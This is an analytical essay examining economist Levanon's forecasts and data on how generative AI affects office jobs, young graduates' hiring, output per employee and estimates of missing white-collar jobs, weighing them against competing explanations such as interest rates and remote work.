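Most of the forecast rests on the claim that demand will lag, but the report gives no estimate for this. Suppose AI lets each of a firm's employees produce 20 percent more. The firm needs about 8 percent fewer people if its sales rise by 10 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.20 = 0.92), but about 8 percent more if lower prices raise sales by 30 percent. The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which differs between, say, tax returns and software. Levanon expects price cuts to come after layoffs, but in a very competitive industry prices could start falling as soon as costs do, and fewer people would lose their jobs before demand rises.

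His own historical example counts against the claim. By Levanon's account, the total number of bank tellers rose in the 1970s and 1980s and did not decline until 2011, although many people expected cash machines to make tellers partly obsolete when banks introduced them in the 1970s. Each branch had fewer tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The economist James Bessen's data, in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), show a similar pattern, with teller numbers steady or slightly up as the machines spread. Levanon concluded that automation may increase demand "in hard-to-predict ways", but on the next page of the report he predicts that demand will fall behind.

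The later history of tellers is more favorable to him. The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Teller employment has fallen nearly 30 percent since 2010, and the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* attributes the decline partly to digital banking and mobile apps. Cash machines took over some of tellers' tasks, while banking apps give customers less reason to visit a branch at all. Generative AI could affect occupations in either way, or in one way and then the other, as happened to tellers.

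The recovery at the end of the forecast is uncertain as well. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces demand before lower prices can raise it. Levanon also expected most of the gains to go to investors and senior technology employees, whose extra spending on luxury goods, restaurants and personal services would increase demand for blue-collar workers. That would do little for a laid-off financial analyst who didn't change occupation. Rich households also usually save a larger part of any extra income.

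Levanon connected the forecast to his older work in a chart that sorts occupations by AI impact and labor shortage. He expected a surplus of workers in occupations where AI has a high impact and there is no shortage, such as office support, web development and writing. He expected AI to relieve the shortage of lawyers and actuaries. Nurses, social workers and skilled tradespeople would stay scarce because AI could do little of their work. He put construction workers among the occupations with a low labor shortage, even though his general argument is that manual workers are running out.

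### Older occupations and fewer recruits

Levanon also predicted that the workforce in occupations hit by AI will grow older. When employers cut jobs through attrition, they bring in no young workers, and those who stay get older. In the report, he plots the change in median age against the change in employment by occupation between 2006 and 2021, and median age rose faster in the occupations that shrank. He told SHRM's podcast that he expected the same in white-collar jobs that now employ many young people.

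The chart does not show that technology caused the decline, and some of the aging may come from young people avoiding occupations with poor prospects. Still, the prediction is useful because it gives researchers something to look for before any layoffs occur. By January 2026, Sigelman and colleagues were reporting that entry-level hiring had fallen sharply in AI-exposed fields while overall employment held up, roughly as Levanon had predicted.

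### What he told employers in 2024

On the podcast, Levanon also said he did not expect immediate layoffs, because companies still had to develop tools around ChatGPT, or mass unemployment, because total employment depends on demand in the whole economy. When the host, Tony Lee, suggested that factory robots had simply turned workers into robot managers, Levanon replied that this was true of some workers, but that companies buy robots because they cost less than people, so they let other workers go.

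He sounded more pessimistic elsewhere. According to SHRM, the findings he presented at a forum in February 2024 included "massive layoffs in some roles" and big job losses in finance, publishing and legal services. His slides on labor shortages from the same year include the line "Generative AI will eliminate many office jobs", with no mention of augmentation. These statements are consistent with the podcast if the losses stay within certain occupations and other jobs replace them, as the seven steps require.

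Levanon already used ChatGPT for writing and ideas, and he got "pretty good answers" when he asked it about economics. He called its effect on his work "almost life changing", then admitted to exaggerating a little, and he recommended that companies let employees experiment too. Lee remarked that economists did not seem to be on the list of affected jobs. Levanon didn't correct him, but the report lists economists twice, once among the exposed occupations and once among those where AI would create a surplus.

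### The limits of AI as he saw them

In the report, Levanon wrote that generative AI was not yet especially creative, still had limited critical thinking and low emotional intelligence, got facts wrong, struggled with mathematics and was likely to reproduce biases in its training data. Because of these limitations, he expected creativity, critical thinking and emotional intelligence to become more valuable to employers. He also said on the podcast that deciding what to ask of a company's data would probably remain a human task in the near future.

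Parts of the list are now out of date, most obviously the entry on mathematics. By late 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades. They were also finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, far beyond the help with sections of code that Levanon described. The exposure scores cannot reflect this progress because they measure how closely an AI application is related to a human ability. The relation between language modeling and written comprehension, for example, does not depend on how good the model is. The task-based rating could reflect the progress only if the institute repeated the exercise with current models.

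## Data on graduates, office jobs and output

Since 2025 Levanon has looked beyond exposure scores for AI's effects on actual outcomes, mainly in a report on young graduates and an article comparing output with employment in office industries. Both document weak white-collar hiring. Economists disagree about how much of this weakness comes from AI, and Levanon's own answers have varied.

### The 2025 report on young graduates

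Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025), in *No Country for Young Grads*, argue that a bachelor's degree has stopped being a dependable way into professional work, for the "first time in modern history". These are their main numbers:

- Unemployment among 20-to-24-year-olds with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 5.2 percent in 2018–19 to 6.2 percent in the two years through June 2025, according to the higher-education newsletter On EdTech's *Many explanations are making premature analysis on recent grad unemployment*.
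- The unemployment gap between graduates and peers with less education was the narrowest in 30 years, and layoff rates for young graduates had nearly doubled since before the pandemic, according to The College Fix's *Job market for recent college grads ‘deteriorating rapidly,’ new report finds*.
- In the class of 2023, 52 percent were underemployed, meaning that their jobs did not require a degree, as Ticong (2025), in *College Degree Advantage Shrinks to 30-Year Low As AI Does Entry-Level Work*, reported.

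The institute also found that the entry-level share of jobs fell from 43 to 28 percent in software, from 35 to 22 percent in data work and from 41 to 26 percent in consulting, according to Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025).

The rise in unemployment amounts to one more jobless person per hundred young graduates in the labor force. The drop in the entry-level share of jobs looks more dramatic, but that share can fall without any loss of junior jobs. If employers advertise 43 junior and 57 senior jobs one year, and 43 junior and 111 senior jobs a few years later, the junior share drops from 43 to 28 percent.

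Levanon and his co-authors name four causes. AI can now do the research, first drafts and basic data analysis that junior staff used to learn from, a change they call the "Expertise Upheaval". Employers found during the pandemic that they could manage with smaller, more experienced teams, and became wary of training people who might leave. AI then made it easier to keep teams small. Finally, colleges produce more graduates than there are jobs for. The résumé company MyPerfectResume puts the projected surplus at 7 to 11 million by 2034. Ticong's article describes this surplus as new graduates already flooding the market.

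The surplus would be a problem even without AI. It is the other half of Levanon's labor-shortage theory. Under that theory, graduates were already heading for a harder job market before ChatGPT was released.

In an interview about the report, BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Levanon named only two causes, AI and the surplus of graduates, and described AI's role differently. He said employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon, so they see no reason to hire and train a new graduate today. If so, a company could stop recruiting before AI can do the work, and low use of AI would not disprove his explanation. This version is harder to test, however, because expectations are hard to observe.

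He compared the situation with the decline of manufacturing in the Midwest and parts of the South. He thought the damage would be less severe this time because it would be spread across the country, but he expected "a prolonged period of weakness" in office work. He also asked how his own profession would get new economists if nobody hired research assistants. He answered that more people would go to graduate school first, which would leave employers with highly educated recruits who had never worked in an office.

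### Underemployment before generative AI

The 52 percent figure is a problem for the claim that a degree has only now become unreliable, because the institute had published almost the same finding about earlier graduates in February 2024. *Talent Disrupted* (Hanson, Salerno and colleagues, 2024), a joint report with the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, found that only about half of graduates get a college-level job within a year. Fifty-two percent were underemployed after one year and 45 percent after ten, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *More Than Half Of Recent 4-Year College Grads Are Underemployed*. Sigelman and Mels de Zeeuw contributed to both reports, but Levanon is not among the named contributors to the 2024 one.

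Anyone ten years out of college in that study had graduated by early 2014, so generative AI cannot explain why so many of them started in jobs that needed no degree, or why 45 percent were in such jobs a decade later. *Pomp and Circumstances*, from the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, reports that a 2018 study put underemployment at 47 percent for women and 37 percent for men. The researchers changed their weighting between the two studies, so the numbers do not show whether underemployment grew. But Strada's web page for the later report, *Talent Disrupted* (2024), cites research going back to the 1970s in which the share of graduates working in shops, bars and driving jobs increased greatly over several decades.

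Levanon and his co-authors have a better case on unemployment, where graduates have lost much of what used to be a clear advantage. But the decline began too early for AI to have started it. In an article for the nonprofit SSTI, Skinner uses New York Fed data to date the change to October 2018, when recent graduates' unemployment rose above the rate for all workers and stayed there. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI in September 2023. On EdTech notes that the institute's own chart shows the gap growing from at least the late 2010s.

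On EdTech also objects that the report relies heavily on employers' anecdotes and on judgments of what AI could do, but says the predicted change in how people gain expertise will probably come. That seems fair, because the report is stronger as a forecast about junior work than as an explanation of the past ten years.

### Output per employee in the white-collar core

In a Substack article that Axios quoted in February 2026, Levanon wrote about the "white-collar core," his name for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Together, these sectors produce more than 40 percent of US GDP. The article doesn't rely on what employers say.

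Levanon divides each industry's inflation-adjusted GDP, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, by its employment, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to get output per employee. If output rises by 3 percent while employment falls by 0.5 percent, output per employee rises by about 3.5 percent (1.03 ÷ 0.995 = 1.035). He then compares the white-collar core with the rest of the private sector over one year and over six years.

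For decades the white-collar core added workers as it grew, except around recessions. After 2022 its output kept rising while employment leveled off and then edged down, so output per employee grew faster. The rest of the private sector showed no comparable change. Levanon concludes that the economy has become more productive in the industries that used to hire the most graduates, and that many people were wrong to infer hidden economic weakness from poor job growth. If that continues, hiring may not "snap back" when growth picks up.

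He admits that he counts employees rather than hours worked, and that the two agencies define industries slightly differently. Another difficulty is that the six-year comparison runs from the year to September 2019 to the year to September 2025, so more than half the period is from before ChatGPT. Professional and business services also include temporary-help agencies, security guards and janitors. If agencies cut temporary staff in warehouses, output per employee in the "white-collar core" can rise even if office work has not changed. The information sector includes software companies, whose sales may grow quickly without much extra staff, as they did long before generative AI.

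Levanon calls AI a "plausible contributor" because these industries handle many documents, reports and routine customer requests, but writes that the data "cannot isolate its specific role". The article is good evidence that these industries have grown without a matching rise in hiring, but the data would look much the same if the cause were better software, outsourcing or managers correcting earlier mistakes.

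### How many jobs are missing

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*, a February 2026 article on Levanon's analysis, reported that jobs in the white-collar core had fallen 1.9 percent from their peak in November 2022, while jobs in the rest of the private sector had risen 4.1 percent. The core had gained an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 and lost 191,000 a year since the peak. Axios calculated that the core would have had 2.3 million more workers if the earlier growth had continued.

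In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which found a smaller shortfall of 1.5 million. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers retrain for an economy with AI, with support from two dozen large companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, credit the report to unnamed researchers at the two organizations, so Levanon may not have worked on it.

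| | Axios, February 2026 | Institute and RAISE US, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years used for the trend | 2010–19 | 2005–19 |
| Missing jobs | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Fall in employment | 1.9% since November 2022 | about 700,000 since April 2023 |
| Rest of the economy | up 4.1% (private sector) | up 4.4 million jobs |

The later estimate is lower even though white-collar employment had not recovered. Most of the difference probably comes from the base period. Average growth was slower over 2005 to 2019, which includes the Great Recession, than over 2010 to 2019, which was one long recovery. Suppose an industry had 30 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 31.5 million six years later. A trend of 600,000 new jobs a year would have brought it to 33.6 million, so the shortfall is 2.1 million. A trend of 400,000 would have brought it to 32.4 million, so the shortfall is only 0.9 million.

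Axios's figure for the gap would have grown by more than 400,000 between February and November on the 2010–19 trend even if no company had cut a job. Both trends also depend on the supply of workers growing as it did before 2020, but Levanon himself says that the working-age population has stopped growing. This objection is weaker for office jobs because the supply of graduates is still increasing, but it is a reason not to read either number as a count of jobs lost to AI.

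The actual fall in employment is the more reliable number because it doesn't depend on a trend. According to the November report, the entry-level share of postings also fell in industries that use AI widely. In the year to June 2026, it was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. For example, a share that averaged 30 percent would have dropped to between 27.6 and 29.1 percent, a much smaller fall than those in software, data work and consulting.

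### Over-hiring, interest rates and remote work

According to the November report, AI may not explain the whole gap, and higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may also contribute. Under the hiring explanation, companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and have been correcting for it since. Axios doubts that such a correction would last more than three years.

Its own figures give another reason for doubt. The difference between a yearly gain of 569,000 jobs and a yearly loss of 191,000 is 760,000 a year, or about 2.3 million over three years, which is the entire shortfall. If Axios drew its trend line from 2019, white-collar employment was about on that line at its November 2022 peak, so there was no large excess to correct. Individual industries such as software could still have been overstaffed.

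Interest rate rises fit the timing of the start of the slowdown better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *What is really happening to jobs*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after rates began rising but before ChatGPT's release. The Harvard economist David Deming also thinks the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT, but he suspects remote work is the cause, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). New employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so a company with remote staff has less reason to hire beginners. The New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not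 explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

These explanations are difficult to separate because they apply to many of the same jobs. A financial analyst, for example, can work from home, and AI can do much of the analyst's work. The best evidence for the AI explanation comes from later data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. They find no widespread job displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

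According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for other causes, the decline among young workers was not notable until 2024. By then AI was much more capable and more companies were using it. This suggests that something else began the slowdown and AI later added to it. Axios gives a similar account, in which companies cut staff in 2023, streamlined their work to cope, and from 2025 used AI, or the expectation of it, to go further. Levanon's charts show the break in 2022, which is consistent with an earlier cause, but they can't show when AI became important.

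### Unemployment and hiring in exposed jobs

According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. If AI were destroying office jobs on a large scale, the rate should have risen most for the most exposed workers. The exposure scores come from Felten, Raj and Seamans, whose method Levanon used in 2024, so he can't easily blame the result on a bad measure.

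But the unemployment measure leaves out part of what he describes. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job belongs to no exposure group. A graduate who works in a bar counts as employed in a low-exposure occupation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) study how people move in and out of work. They matched workers in the household survey to scores for their occupations' exposure to AI, and used job postings to measure how far employers had adopted it. Workers with high exposure and adoption still had lower unemployment than others. Since the arrival of language models, however, their chance of finding a job had fallen more than other workers', while their relative risk of losing one had hardly changed.

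Ahn and Carollo also find that unemployment rose more in this group than in others, which seems to contradict SIEPR. But they use different exposure scores and take adoption into account, so their group of workers is not the same as SIEPR's. Less-exposed workers also usually suffer more than exposed office workers when the economy slows, so the similar rise in both groups in SIEPR's data is less reassuring than it looks.

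The effect is small so far. Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people in a labor force of about 170 million. The natural rate is the unemployment that remains when the economy is neither overheated nor in a slump. They also see recent signs of recovery in hiring for jobs exposed to AI.

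Their results support the view of Levanon's institute that the missing workers are mostly people companies never hired. The results fit less well with the 2025 report's finding that layoff rates nearly doubled among young graduates, although layoffs could rise in that small group without changing the average for all exposed workers.

Other findings are less favorable to an AI explanation. SIEPR cites one study in which companies that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years, and another in which postings for software developers had recently grown faster than postings for other jobs. The first result does not show that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to buy AI. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) argues in *Class of 2026* that AI is unlikely to be the main cause because unemployment rose over three years for young people with and without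 degrees. The 2025 report found that unemployment rates for less-educated people had generally fallen, but it measured from 2016–17. EPI measured from the unusually strong job market of the early 2020s, when almost any group's unemployment had room to rise.

A Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. It also warns against relying on companies' explanations, because a chief executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to hiring too many people. This problem affects Levanon's account of what employers expect from AI, but not his output figures.

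### How firmly Levanon blames AI

Levanon told Axios only that the shrinking office jobs are also "at the top of the exposure measures to AI", which is true but doesn't establish a cause. About a month later, in slides for a March 2026 conference, he wrote that AI "is starting to eliminate office jobs" and that strong productivity growth was "partly due to AI". Slides leave little room for qualifications, but he presented as fact what he had called plausible in his article.

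By December 2026 he also credited AI with keeping the economy out of recession. In the Global Finance interview with Daly, he put underlying GDP growth at about 3 percent, citing heavy company spending on data centers, chips, energy and research, and rising technology shares that had made many households richer. He said these effects of AI outweighed the drag from tariffs, federal layoffs and uncertainty.

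Spending on AI increases sales at software companies and banks even if none of their employees use AI. Some of the extra output per employee in the white-collar core could therefore come from the investment boom rather than from AI doing office work, the mechanism in Levanon's article. If so, that extra output might fade when the spending does, and the separation of growth from hiring would be less permanent than he suggests.

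He also changed his view of manual work. In 2024 he had written that generative AI might harm blue-collar workers the least. Now he said that the effects were already visible among drivers and warehouse workers and would increasingly reach restaurants and hotels. He had long predicted shortages in some of these jobs.
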